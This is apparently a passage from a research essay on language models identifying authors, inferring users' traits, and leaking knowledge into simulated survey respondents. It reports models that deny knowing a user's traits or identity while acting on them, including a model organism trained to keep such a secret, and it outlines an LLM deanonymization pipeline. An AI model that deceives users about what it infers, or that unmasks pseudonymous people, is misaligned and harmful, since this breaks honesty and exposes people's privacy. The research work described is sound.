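| Reddit comments (1,258) | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

The ICML figures include guesses with small differences in the name, such as an abbreviated first name. If the name must match exactly, Fable 5.2's score drops from 55.4% to 50.1%. Both scores are far above chance. A random pick from the list of all 3,342 reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time, and the models did not have the list.

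Hardly any of these reviewers can be known for asking models to guess authors, so the objection to Piper's tests doesn't apply. Memorisation can't explain Opus 5.5's results on the public texts either, since those texts all appeared after its release. Memorisation is harder to rule out for Fable 5.2, which came out about ten days after the collection ended. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the end of its training data, but such dates usually don't cover the later stages of training. The comparison between models is also imperfect, because Fable 5.2 and DeepSeek ran with a higher reasoning setting than the other three.

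On Reddit, a discussion site where most people use pseudonyms, the models had to give the username. Fable 5.2 did so for 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over a year. The figure was 13% for people with 1 to 50 posts and 2% for those with none. The sample doesn't represent ordinary Reddit comments, because Desai and colleagues kept only comments of at least 200 words, mostly from forums on technical and academic subjects. Within the sample, accuracy ranged from 13% in a forum about anthropology to 79% in one about the programming language C++. Active users also contributed more comments, which raises the overall score. Fable 5.2's average falls from 31% to 24% when every user counts equally.

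The detection program Pangram classified about half of the public reviews as written by an AI. The models each named the reviewer for only 1–4% of these. Without them, Fable 5.2's score on public reviews rises from 21% to 39%. If a reviewer supplies a few opinions and a language model writes the sentences, little of the reviewer's own style is left to recognise.

Desai and colleagues also compared the models' confidence with their accuracy. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 reported an average confidence of 17% but was right 27% of the time. When its confidence was 25% or higher, it was right 87% of the time. Only 0.3% of all answers were wrong despite a confidence of at least 80%. DeepSeek was the most confident of the five models and the least accurate, so a figure like the 92% in janus's report means little until someone has compared the confidence of the model that gave it with its accuracy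 on many texts.

Repeated runs also suggest that Fable 5.2 was not guessing at random. Over five runs on the Reddit comments, it was right every time for 25% of them and wrong every time for 63%. Its answers often changed between runs, but usually from one wrong name to another. Shanahan and colleagues suggested looking for this pattern, in which answers stay the same where the model has the information and vary where it is making something up.

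### Searching the web for a person

A model with web access can often identify people it has learned nothing about. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does this. A model summarises everything a person has posted under a pseudonym into a profile that includes details such as their career, location and interests. The agent then searches the web for somebody who matches it.

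Lermen and colleagues chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose accounts linked to their LinkedIn pages, so that they could check the agent's answers. They then removed the links and other direct identifiers. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn pages are easier to find than most people who post under a pseudonym.

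They also built a more controlled version, in which the attacker has a large collection of candidate profiles instead of the whole web. A model extracts identifying details from the posts, a search program retrieves the most similar candidates, and a stronger model compares those in detail. The system accepts only matches above a chosen level of confidence. When they set this level so that 99% of accepted matches were correct, the system linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile. Without the detailed comparison, it linked only 4.4%. An adapted version of an older method, which researchers had used to identify Netflix users from their film ratings, linked 0.1%.

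The system built by Lermen and colleagues may be the greater danger to somebody who wants to remain anonymous. They think it uses the same clues a skilled investigator would use, only much more cheaply. But it is weak evidence of what a predictor knows, because the identity comes from a web page or a candidate profile. In the test by Desai and colleagues, the name had to come from the model's weights.

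### Style, subject and citations

A correct name doesn't show which clues the model used. Reviewers often cite their own papers, for example, and a model could exploit this without recognising anyone's prose. Of the 1,559 public reviews, 106 contained such a citation. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 80% of these, compared with 17% of the others. Self-citations are a strong clue, but too few reviews contained them to account for most of the correct answers.

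A model might also know who works on a subject. Desai and colleagues tested this with 34 recent papers that Pangram classified as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract and asked it to name two researchers who worked on the problem, telling it that they were not asking who wrote the paper. Opus 5.5 named a co-author for 12% of the papers when given the keywords and 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked for the author, it was right for 76%.

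So the subject accounts for much of the accuracy on papers. The rise from 53% to 76% is not necessarily due to style, because the full text also contains citations and many more details of the research. In another experiment, Desai and colleagues instructed Gemini 4 Argon to rewrite each text to disguise the author's style without changing the meaning. On the contributed reviews, the accuracy of Argon and Opus 5.5 fell from about 41% to about 15%. On papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%.

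Both results make sense if the models combine whatever evidence a text offers. A paper's content is the main clue to who wrote it, but a review is about somebody else's work, so identifying the reviewer depends more on writing style. Rewriting can also remove small details, so the drop on reviews is probably not entirely due to the change in style.

Longer texts were easier to attribute, but the gain was modest. Fable 5.2 named the author for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of stories over 4,000 words. If every token added new evidence, a text eight times as long would make identification nearly certain for any author the model had learned about. So many of the later tokens must repeat earlier evidence, or the model had learned too little about the author for more text to help.

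### Familiarity with the author

Exposure in training appears to matter most. The developers don't publish their training data, so Desai and colleagues estimated exposure indirectly. For fiction, they used the number of ratings an author had on the book site Goodreads. Fable 5.2 recognised 4% of stories by authors without a profile there, 50% of those by authors with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and every story by an author with more than 10,000.

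They also found a simpler method, which was to give the model only a name or username and ask it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3.

These ratings predicted success better than public measures of activity did. When a Reddit account that Opus 5.5 identified is compared with one that it did not, the identified account has the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time and more recent posts about 78% of the time. Even among accounts with similar numbers of posts, Opus 5.5 identified far more of those it rated as familiar.

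One model's ratings also predicted another model's accuracy, so the ratings may largely measure how well known a person is, rather than show that a model can report what its weights contain. Either way, a tester can ask a few quick questions about a name to gauge whether the model is likely to recognise that person's writing, even if the developer keeps the training data secret.

The same knowledge helps a model imitate the writer. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forums they posted in, and asked it to write two comments in the style of each. They then had Opus 5.5 guess who had written the imitations. For accounts that it had rated as familiar and identified from real comments, it named the intended person from at least one imitation in 74 of 166 cases. For accounts that were neither familiar nor identified, it did so in none of 149.

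We would expect this from the mixture formula. A predictor recognises an author using the probability that the author would write a given word, and it needs the same probability to continue in that author's voice. But since Opus 5.5 both wrote and judged the imitations, the test doesn't show whether they would convince anyone who knows the person. Opus 5.5 may have written a caricature and then recognised it.

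### Invented explanations for correct guesses

Piper thought many of the reasons the models gave for naming her were nonsense. Claude supported its guess about the film review by claiming that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, famously love the film. Piper doubts this. ChatGPT told her that the college essay clearly came from someone who would go on to explain complex policy ideas for a living. She thinks the models respond to habits of prose too subtle for her to notice, then make up the kind of reasoning a detective might give.

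Branwen described a case in which ChatGPT correctly recognised Scott Alexander as the author of a recent Reddit comment, but included a Reddit username that doesn't exist in its explanation. Branwen argued that the model would have had the right username if it had looked up the comment or seen it in training. The error suggests that the model inferred the author from the text and added at least part of the explanation afterwards.

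The explanations in the larger study were more accurate. Desai and colleagues extracted factual claims from four models' explanations for 2,000 ICML reviews and had Gemini 4 Argon check them using Google Search. Argon found support for 95.9% of the 5,414 claims it assessed, but it was also one of the four models, so the check was not independent. Even a true claim about a reviewer may not have influenced the model's choice of name.

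Changing the text is a better test of whether a stated reason mattered. Desai and colleagues did this in another part of the study, where models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models were common. The researchers took 190 documents containing dates and changed every year to 2026. At most four of Opus 5.5's verdicts on who had written the prose changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt, so its verdicts hardly depended on the dates. The weaker DeepSeek model, however, changed 30 of its 190 verdicts on whether the ideas came from a person or an AI, 29 of them to AI.

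Even so, the explanations give some indication of whether an answer is right. Fable 5.2's answers tended to be correct when it cited a reviewer's technical reasoning or references to earlier work, and were more often wrong when it wrote about the layout of the review or remarked that the reviewer was anonymous. A tester can use such patterns to decide which answers to trust, without assuming that the model accurately describes how it reached them.

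### Names that appear only under some conditions

A model's accuracy also depends on how long it reasons before it answers, which users can set. Desai and colleagues varied the reasoning setting on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. Fable 5.2 was right about 90% of the time at every setting for accounts it rated as very familiar. For accounts it rated as only a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest. A second calculation, which seems to include only the comments the model answered at both settings, shows a larger gain, from 8.4% to 44.2%.

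That group contained only 19 accounts, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Opus 5.5 and Argon also improved most on accounts they knew slightly. Desai and colleagues compare this to earlier findings that reasoning helps models recall rare facts more than common ones. The models could not search for information about the authors, so the extra reasoning added none. A tester who used only the lowest setting would have underestimated how many people Fable 5.2 could identify.

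The program through which people reach a model can have a similar effect. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when reached through the API, and for 323, about a quarter, when reached through Claude Code. These refusals reflect how the assistant behaves in a particular setting, so a tester who counted them as failures would underestimate what the model knows about authors. In an ordinary chat, nobody asks who wrote the user's messages, and an assistant may deny knowing anything about its user even when it could infer the user's age or education, or give a name, from the same text.

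## What a chat assistant infers about its user and does not say

Suppose a user writes a few paragraphs to a chat assistant about their job, commute and bad knee. The model may be able to infer the user's age if asked. It may also have represented the age internally without being asked. The assistant may even be tailoring its advice to a sixty-year-old while denying that it knows the user's age.

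Researchers need separate evidence to show that a model can infer something about its user, that it did so before being asked, and that the inference affects its replies. A correct guess on request doesn't show that the model had already made the guess, and information that researchers find inside a network may have no effect on what the assistant writes.

### Inferring facts on request

For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments and asked nine models to infer eight attributes of each writer. In one illustrative comment, the writer complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is common.

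GPT-4 did best, guessing 85.5% of the attributes correctly on its first guess. Its accuracy was 97.8% for sex, 92.7% for place of birth, 91.5% for relationship status and 86.2% for location. It did worse on age (78.3%), occupation (71.6%), education (67.8%) and income (62.5%).

"Correct" here means that GPT-4's answer matched the label the researchers had assigned after reading the profile themselves. Labelling took them about 112 hours, and they estimate that a model does the same work 240 times faster at a hundredth of the cost. They could see which forum each comment came from, which the models could not, and they could search the web in the hardest cases. GPT-4 was correct more often on attributes that had typically required a search (84.2%) than on some that had required only careful reasoning (77.9%). Its training data presumably contained the facts the researchers had to look up, such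 as where people drink a particular local drink.

The study treats human labels as the correct answers, so it can't show that a model outperforms people overall. The researchers also labeled only what they found evidence for in a profile. They assigned a sex to just 311 of the 520 profiles, so 97.8% is not the probability that GPT-4 can tell an arbitrary user's sex.

The 2024 forum post *Language Models Model Us* avoids both problems by using what people said about themselves. GPT-3.5 read about 300 words from each of several hundred essays that users of the dating site OKCupid wrote in 2012. The baseline in the table is based only on how common each answer is.

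| Attribute | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 50.4% | 86% |
| College education | 55.6% | 79% |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% |
| Age (up to 30, or over 30) | 53.2% | 66% |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% |

GPT-3.5 did much worse on sexual orientation than it would have by answering "straight" every time. It also did slightly worse than the baseline on age under a score that penalises confident errors. Removing every profile with words that revealed the writer's sex lowered its accuracy on sex only from 90% to 88%. The OKCupid essays may have been in GPT-3.5's training data, but it also identified the writer's sex correctly for 80% of a set of student essays that were too recent to have been included.

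*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a later system that works without a fixed list of attributes. Its GPT-4 agents read a Reddit user's posts and record whatever they can infer. They found an average of 86 attributes per user, with reported accuracy between 85% and 100%. These accuracy figures aren't directly comparable with the 85.5% in the older study, because a system that chooses what to infer can skip the hard attributes. Models released in 2026 can often name the author of a text, which is a much harder task, so they are probably better at inferring age or occupation too.

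A model may also guess who its user is when the text contains almost no evidence. *DAIQ* (2025) tested whether models would assign demographic attributes to someone from a single question. Many did, drawing on stereotypes about professions and tone. How often they did so hardly changed between runs or sampling temperatures, so the models seem to have fixed assumptions about who asks such questions. This limits Shanahan and colleagues' check of regenerating an answer many times, because a guess based on a stereotype can be stable too.

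An operator can also tell a model to make these inferences without showing them to the user. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with hidden instructions to find out the user's location, age and sex. In each round, GPT-4 wrote what it had inferred in a private note, then wrote a public message that left those inferences out. Other copies of GPT-4 played the users, with instructions not to reveal the information. The chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time. An ordinary assistant isn't told to keep such notes, so researchers look for the same information in its activations.

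### Information inside the network

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that shows people what a chatbot has inferred about them. They trained probes, like the one Karvonen used to estimate chess players' ratings, on the activations of Meta's Llama-2-Chat-13B. GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 model generated the training conversations by role-playing users of a given age, sex, education or socioeconomic status.

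One set of probes read the model's activations after a prompt that asked it about the user. A second set read them at the end of the user's own message. Only the second set tests whether the model has information about the user without being asked, and its accuracy was 91–96%, depending on the attribute.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of this accuracy requires a language model by training a simple classifier on the words and short strings of characters in the same synthetic conversations.

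| Attribute | Chance | Wording alone | Probe, unasked | Probe, after a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Sex | 50% | 92% | 91% | 94% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 93% | 96% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 95% | 97% |

The wording alone predicts every attribute slightly better than the unasked probes do. Apparently, a model playing an elderly or poor user writes in such a stereotyped way that its vocabulary reveals the attribute. Activations carry information about the words the network has just read, so a probe could succeed by detecting that vocabulary. The probes' high accuracy therefore doesn't show that Llama had formed an estimate of the user. Llama may still have formed one, but a classifier that is already right 98% of the time from the wording leaves a probe almost no room to do better.

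The dashboard study also tested the probes on 19 people chatting with the model. This is a harder test because real people don't write like stereotypes of their age group. Average accuracy rose from about 55% early in a conversation to about 80% later. But the participants could see the estimates as they typed, which may have changed how they wrote.

Users of the dashboard could correct an estimate, for example by raising the level of education. The program then altered the activations to match, and the chatbot's answers changed. The user's messages stayed the same, so their vocabulary can't explain the change. As with Karvonen's skill vector, the result shows that the network can use this kind of information to produce its output, but not what it had inferred about a particular user before the activations were altered.

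Other studies suggest that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on how plainly a conversation reveals the attribute. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), users began by introducing themselves, and some stated their demographic group outright. The probes reached 100% accuracy. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), probes on Gemma and Llama models did better than guessing the most common group only in some later layers.

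*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) examined a Qwen model that stores a running summary of the text it has read. A probe used less than 0.2% of the numbers in that summary to estimate the ages of 300 synthetic authors, with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for guessing the median age. The probe never received the text and was tested on authors it had not seen in training. But the summary comes from the text, so Garg's question about wording applies here too.

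### Using a fact while denying it

A model's answers to questions that aren't about the user can still reveal what it assumes about them. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls such an assumption a revealed belief. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model recommends a renewal centre in Tokyo, it has treated the user as living in Japan, whatever it would say if asked about the user's nationality.

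Choi and colleagues tested what Llama 3.1 8B infers about a user's sex, using real conversations whose participants had filled in a demographic survey. After each conversation, they asked Llama to write a hypothetical obituary or Wikipedia information box for the user, and recorded the sex it assumed. They also trained a decoder, a second model that answers questions about Llama's activations. The decoder's answers matched the user's actual sex 61% of the time, compared with 56% for Llama's own answers when asked directly. The decoder matched the sex Llama had assumed in the obituary or information box 73% of the time.

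The results fit the idea that a model can act on an assumption it doesn't reliably report, but the effect is modest. The request can also create the assumption it is supposed to measure. When Choi and colleagues asked for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found only two requests without such a strong bias, and those worked for just one attribute in the smaller of their two models.

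A model can also encode information about its user that has little effect on the assistant's reports or advice. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small forum study of Llama 3.2 3B, found that probes could separate four age groups, but the model seldom mentioned the user's age or adapted to it.

The clearest example of a model that uses a fact about its user but denies knowing it is a *model organism*, a model that researchers train to have a particular flaw so that they can test methods for detecting it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions about subjects such as health and lifestyle. Every answer suited a woman in one version and a man in another. No training example stated the user's sex, and further examples taught the model to deny knowing it.

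Cywiński and colleagues tested the training with questions that had two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's sex. The original Gemma scored near chance, while the fine-tuned model did about as well as the original did when the prompt stated the user's sex. But when a user asked the version trained to treat them as female to reveal their sex "just between us", it replied that it had no information about it and could not determine it from the conversation.

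Cywiński and colleagues then had a smaller model act as an auditor and guess the user's sex, with a 50% chance of being right by luck. Asking the secret-keeping model directly helped little, because it mostly refused and its refusals contained no clue. The auditor was right more than 90% of the time with methods that made the model continue a text in which someone was already revealing the secret. Some of these methods had the model continue the assistant's own reply, and others had it write the user's next message. The second approach is based on the idea that training ties secrecy to the assistant character, so the same network may reveal the secret when it writes as someone else.

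Methods that read the activations also helped the auditor, but less. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because the model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the activations may not contain it at that moment.

The experiment shows that a network can use a fact in its advice while its assistant character denies knowing it. It is weak evidence about ordinary assistants, because the researchers trained the model to do both and fixed the user's sex in its weights. The version trained to treat users as female gives every user advice for a woman, even if the user has just written three paragraphs that suggest a man. The model never learned to infer a user's sex from the conversation and then deny knowing it.

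### Patrick Stevens's replication

Stevens tried Kelsey Piper's experiment on himself in April 2026 and described the result in *Claude knows who you are*. He cleared his custom instructions, changed his account name to "Unknown Visitor" and opened an incognito chat with Claude Opus 4.7. When he asked what it knew about him, Claude claimed to know nothing.

In a separate chat, Stevens gave Claude a passage describing a move in Brazilian jiu-jitsu and told it not to search the web. The prompt praised Claude's skill at identifying authors and said that another Claude had already named him. Claude reliably named him, although it sometimes insisted that the task was impossible and needed encouragement first. Stevens had written the passage that month and believes he had hardly ever written publicly about jiu-jitsu. He concluded that Claude had recognised him by his style alone.

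Readers who tried Stevens's prompt got mixed results. One got the names of other writers from the same online community, and another failed in four attempts across two models. Stevens's own success rate fell from about 90% one day to about 15% the next, and he could not explain the drop. He argued that even 10% would support his claim, which seems right, since Claude would almost never pick his name by chance. But a commenter pointed out that if a thousand people ran such a test and ten succeeded, those ten would be much more likely to post about it. The reported successes are therefore weak evidence of how often Claude can identify a minor writer.

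Commenters also questioned whether Claude used only style. The passage is recognisably British, and one reader found that Claude named Stevens at once when told this. If the prompt's manner and its talk of experiments already suggest a particular online community, British English may leave few candidates. Another user found that Claude received an approximate location even in incognito mode. Stevens reproduced his result after turning off web search and routing his connection through other countries, so Claude probably didn't need his real location. Claude never named him from the prompt without the passage, but this doesn't show whether it used the passage's style or other clues in it.

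One commenter asked Claude to guess a writer's native language from three paragraphs. Without being asked to identify anyone, Claude mentioned the commenter by name as someone who wrote in exactly that way. However, the question had already directed Claude's attention to the writer.

### Whether the denial is false

Claude denied knowing Stevens in a chat that did not contain his passage, when it had only a short question and the name "Unknown Visitor". Its weights evidently held enough about Stevens's writing to recognise him later, but nothing yet connected that knowledge with the person typing. If "I don't know who you are" means that the model can't tell which person is using it, the denial was probably true of both the assistant and the predictor, even though the model later identified him.

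Claude said it could not identify the author of a passage in front of it, then named the author after some encouragement. Its claim was false of both the predictor and the assistant, since the assistant was the character that eventually answered.

An assistant's denial that it knows something about its user may accurately describe what the assistant can report. This defence fails wherever a slightly different question gets the answer. The defence is more plausible for Llama 3.1, where the decoder found a little more about the user's sex than a direct question did. If the model's advice depended on an attribute that no question could get the assistant to state, "I don't know" would accurately describe what the assistant can report, even though the predictor had the information. This is hard to establish, because somebody may always find a better question.

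An assistant can falsely deny an ability without lying. It produces statements about itself the same way it produces other text, and nothing in that process requires the network to check what it can do before it describes its abilities. Most descriptions of language models in Claude's training data are of models that could not name an obscure writer from a paragraph. Fine-tuning may also have rewarded caution about privacy. Either would make the assistant likely to say "I can't do that", whether or not it is true. In the model organism, the researchers trained the denial directly, so their training examples explain it without assuming that the model had a motive.

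A stricter test would look for the inference and the denial in the same conversation. A researcher could write two versions of a user's messages that differ only in a subtle clue to the user's age, then ask the assistant both what it knows about the user and how the user should start exercising. If the exercise advice changed with the clue while the assistant denied in both versions having any idea of the user's age, the denial would be false about that conversation. Stevens's experiment can't show this because the denial and the identification took place in separate chats. The model organism can't either, because its assumption about the user never depends on what the user writes.

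## Simulated survey respondents who know too much

A company that wants to know what shoppers think of a food supplement can send a questionnaire to a thousand people. For far less money, it can have a language model fill in the questionnaire a thousand times, each time as a different character, such as a retired nurse or a student. The results are useful only if each character's answers are based on what such a person would know. But the same model plays every character, and anything it has learned about the supplement can affect every answer.

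### One model playing thousands of people

Researchers call this method silicon sampling. According to *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), the term comes from Argyle and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 demographic backstories and found that its answers reproduced the distribution of opinions in a large American election survey. They did not check whether each simulated person answered as the corresponding real person had.

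Simulated respondents have advantages besides cost. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) mentions that they don't tire, that researchers can question them repeatedly, and that a harmful scenario hurts nobody. Some researchers build "digital twins", or simulated doubles of particular people. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a poll in which Claude Opus 4.6 played the doubles of several thousand members of Pew's survey panel. Each double answered separately, so the doubles of two people with similar profiles could still give different answers.

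Simulated respondents aren't independent just because they answer separately. When a pollster questions more people, their individual errors tend to cancel out, but an error they all share stays the same size. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of the simulated respondents said that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries. Only 42% of real adults said so, and another 19% weren't sure. Because this is a matter of opinion, the simulated respondents may have shared a stereotype of what Americans think rather than knowledge. Either way, adding more of them would not reproduce the disagreement among real adults.

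Peng and colleagues estimated how much this matters across the 164 outcomes in their own studies. The doubles' average answer was typically about as far from the human average as the average of ten real people would be.

### The melting point of aluminium

Shared knowledge is easiest to detect with questions of fact. In an early demonstration, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) tried to reproduce the "wisdom of crowds". In the best-known example of this effect, Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of the weight of an ox. The guesses varied widely, but their median was within 1% of the true weight.

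Aher and colleagues took five general-knowledge questions that 52 people had answered in an earlier study, and wrote five more. Their prompt described a person, such as "Ms. Huang", who could not look anything up and had to make her best guess if unsure. The model then filled in her answer. They combined 500 surnames with the titles Mr., Ms. and Mx. to create 1,500 simulated respondents.

The table shows the median answer to the five older questions, with the interquartile range in brackets. This is the width of the range containing the middle half of the answers. Davinci is the largest GPT-3 model not trained to follow instructions, and text-davinci-003 is a later model with that training.

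| Question | Correct answer | People | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
| 100 °C in degrees Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (0) |

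A range of zero means that at least half of the respondents gave the same answer. With text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, that answer was correct for all ten questions, and GPT-4 differed only in rounding the speeds of sound and light. Aher and colleagues call this the *hyper-accuracy distortion*. It is a clear case of leakage, since in almost any group of 1,500 people, most would not know the melting point of aluminium. In their three other experiments, including a simulation of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, larger models resembled people more closely than smaller ones did. On questions of fact, larger models if anything resembled people less.

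The simulated crowd's median is right because the respondents make almost no errors, whereas Galton's crowd and the low-temperature vote among weak chess players relied on errors cancelling out. When the model is wrong, its respondents make the same error. With text-davinci-002, an intermediate model, at least half of the simulated respondents said a dog has 38 chromosomes, when the correct number is 78.

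Nothing in the prompt stated that Ms. Huang was ignorant. An ideal predictor of real survey answers would still predict that she didn't know the answers, because most people don't know these facts. But the prompt also looked like a quiz, and quiz questions on web pages are often followed by the correct answer. A model could therefore predict web text well and still be a poor guide to what the public knows.

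Aher and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning models to be truthful had caused the distortion. Their comparison of davinci with three later versions was consistent with this, although OpenAI had not published the details of how it trained them. Davinci's wide spread of answers looks more human, but davinci may have been unable to answer correctly. Its median answer for the speed of light was 438,431 metres per second, when the true value is nearly 300 million. To tell whether davinci was imitating people's errors or couldn't do better, one would have to ask it the same questions with a prompt designed to get the right answer.

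There is also a theoretical reason to suspect fine-tuning. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) use a version of the mixture formula to argue that a base model can shift its mixture weights towards whoever seems to be speaking, while fine-tuning imposes one assistant personality that hardly depends on the context. They compared seven base models with their fine-tuned versions on real dialogues. The base models gave human replies about as much probability as their own, while the fine-tuned versions gave their own much more. This is only indirect evidence, because it concerns how people write and not what they know.

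The problem persists in newer models. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models told to play fifth-graders answered more than 95% of questions correctly, compared with 69% for real pupils.

### Giving the model more information about the person

A model can infer little about what somebody knows from a title and a surname. With a fuller description, it might reproduce the person's ignorance too. The studies by Peng and colleagues are a good test of this, because the prompt for each double contained the real person's answers to more than 500 questions. These included 85 questions on cognitive abilities, so the model had evidence of how well the person reasoned.

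The doubles still "tended to display perfect knowledge" in the studies with objectively correct answers, including one on fees and surcharges. Peng and colleagues compare this to the curse of knowledge, people's difficulty in imagining that others don't know what they know.

The personal information seems to have changed the answers rather little. With every answer converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the doubles' answers differed by 0.252 on average from those of the people they represented, but by only 0.175 from those the same model gave with no personal information.

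The model's knowledge of psychology also seems to have influenced the doubles' answers. People tend to keep an option that somebody has preselected for them. The doubles showed this default effect strongly in a classic experiment, but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues think the model had probably learned the classic result from its training data. A researcher who tested the doubles only on famous experiments might conclude that they behaved like people, when the model was repeating published results.

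### An invented twin for every item

Most survey questions have no correct answer. If a simulated shopper rates a supplement 4 out of 7, the researcher can't use an answer key to check whether the model's knowledge influenced the rating. The researcher could ask her whether she has heard of the supplement, but the same model would produce that answer too.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* by inventing things that nobody could know about. They collected obscure but real items of six kinds: supplements, skincare ingredients, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations. For each one they made up a twin with a similar name, such as "psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. The same persona then rated both on a seven-point scale. A persona that is generous or suspicious towards unfamiliar names should treat both names alike, so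 subtracting the twin's rating from the real item's removes this tendency. If the names are well matched, any remaining difference comes from what the model knows about the real item.

Lee and colleagues got 1,158 candidate twins from a language model outside the tested families and a program that recombines parts of words. They discarded 697 because at least one tested model claimed to recognise them, and ended up with 178 pairs. The documented facts about the real item were favourable in 88 pairs and unfavourable in 90.

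The researchers established the persona's ignorance in three ways. In one condition, they stated in the prompt that the person had never heard of the item, whether it was real or invented. In the other two, they described somebody with little knowledge of the field and asked the model whether this person knew the item, before the rating in one condition and after it in the other. For those two conditions, they analyzed only the trials in which the answer was no. The experiment also included expert personas and trials with no persona. The researchers ran it on five models through an API: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. Of the 145,560 trials, 32,760 contained the explicit statement of ignorance.

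### Personas that deny knowing an item but rate it higher

In a separate test with 24 of the real items, Lee and colleagues told the persona it had never heard of the item, then asked whether it knew the item. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered 96 of these questions, and neither ever claimed to know the item.

Under the same explicit statement, however, the personas rated favourable real items 0.324 points higher than their twins, with a 95% interval from 0.243 to 0.407. All five endpoints showed the effect, from 0.188 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.407 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Because 72 of the 88 items got a higher rating than their twin, a few famous items can't explain the effect.

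The effect, 0.324 points, is modest. In one of the conditions without the explicit statement, personas with little knowledge gave the invented counterparts of favourable items an average of 3.37, while expert personas gave the real items an average of 5.51. The effect is about 15% of that gap, which is a rough measure of the difference between ignorance and expertise.

The difference was somewhat larger when the persona had of its own accord denied knowing the item. It was 0.391 points when the question came before the rating and 0.467 when the question came after. In these trials, unlike in Patrick Stevens's experiment with Claude, the denial and the evidence against it came from the same exchange.

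A character who has never heard of psyllium husk should say so, and only the rating departs from the description. This may be because the prompt states that the person doesn't know the item, so the model can answer "no" by repeating it, but the prompt doesn't supply the rating. To get that right, the model would have to work out what the name alone suggests to somebody who knows nothing more, although its activations may already reflect what it has learned about the item. The chess network Maia-2 still represented threats in much the same way when it predicted the moves of players who would miss them. Lee and colleagues had no access to their models' activations, so they could not test this explanation. If it is right, characters set in the past should have the same difficulty with later events.

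Asking a character what it knows therefore tests only whether the model keeps to the character's description when answering that question. To find out what influences the character's other answers, a researcher has to vary what the model could know about and see whether those answers change.

### How an average can hide leakage

For the unfavourable items, the average difference under the explicit statement was only +0.077 points, with an interval from −0.057 to +0.204. The difference varied widely between kinds of item, so the small average does not show that the models kept their unfavourable knowledge out of the ratings.

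Lee and colleagues separate two possible influences on the ratings. A real name may seem familiar, which would change its rating in the same direction whatever the facts are. The facts themselves would raise the rating of a favourable item and lower that of an unfavourable one. If F is the effect of familiarity and S the effect of the facts, a real item's rating minus its twin's should be F + S for favourable items and F − S for unfavourable ones. Averaging these two differences gives F, the symmetric part. Subtracting the unfavourable difference from the favourable one and halving the result gives S, the valence-sensitive part.

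For household chemicals, the differences were +0.285 and −0.565, so

F = (0.285 − 0.565) / 2 = −0.140

S = (0.285 + 0.565) / 2 = +0.425

| Items | Favourable difference | Unfavourable difference | Symmetric part (F) | Valence-sensitive part (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.285 | −0.565 | −0.140 | +0.425 |
| Food additives | +0.505 | −0.153 | +0.176 | +0.329 |
| Skincare | +0.315 | +0.162 | +0.238 | +0.077 |
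| Supplements | +0.328 | +0.184 | +0.256 | +0.072 |
| Brands | +0.505 | +0.631 | +0.568 | −0.063 |
| Civic organisations | +0.052 | +0.244 | +0.148 | −0.096 |

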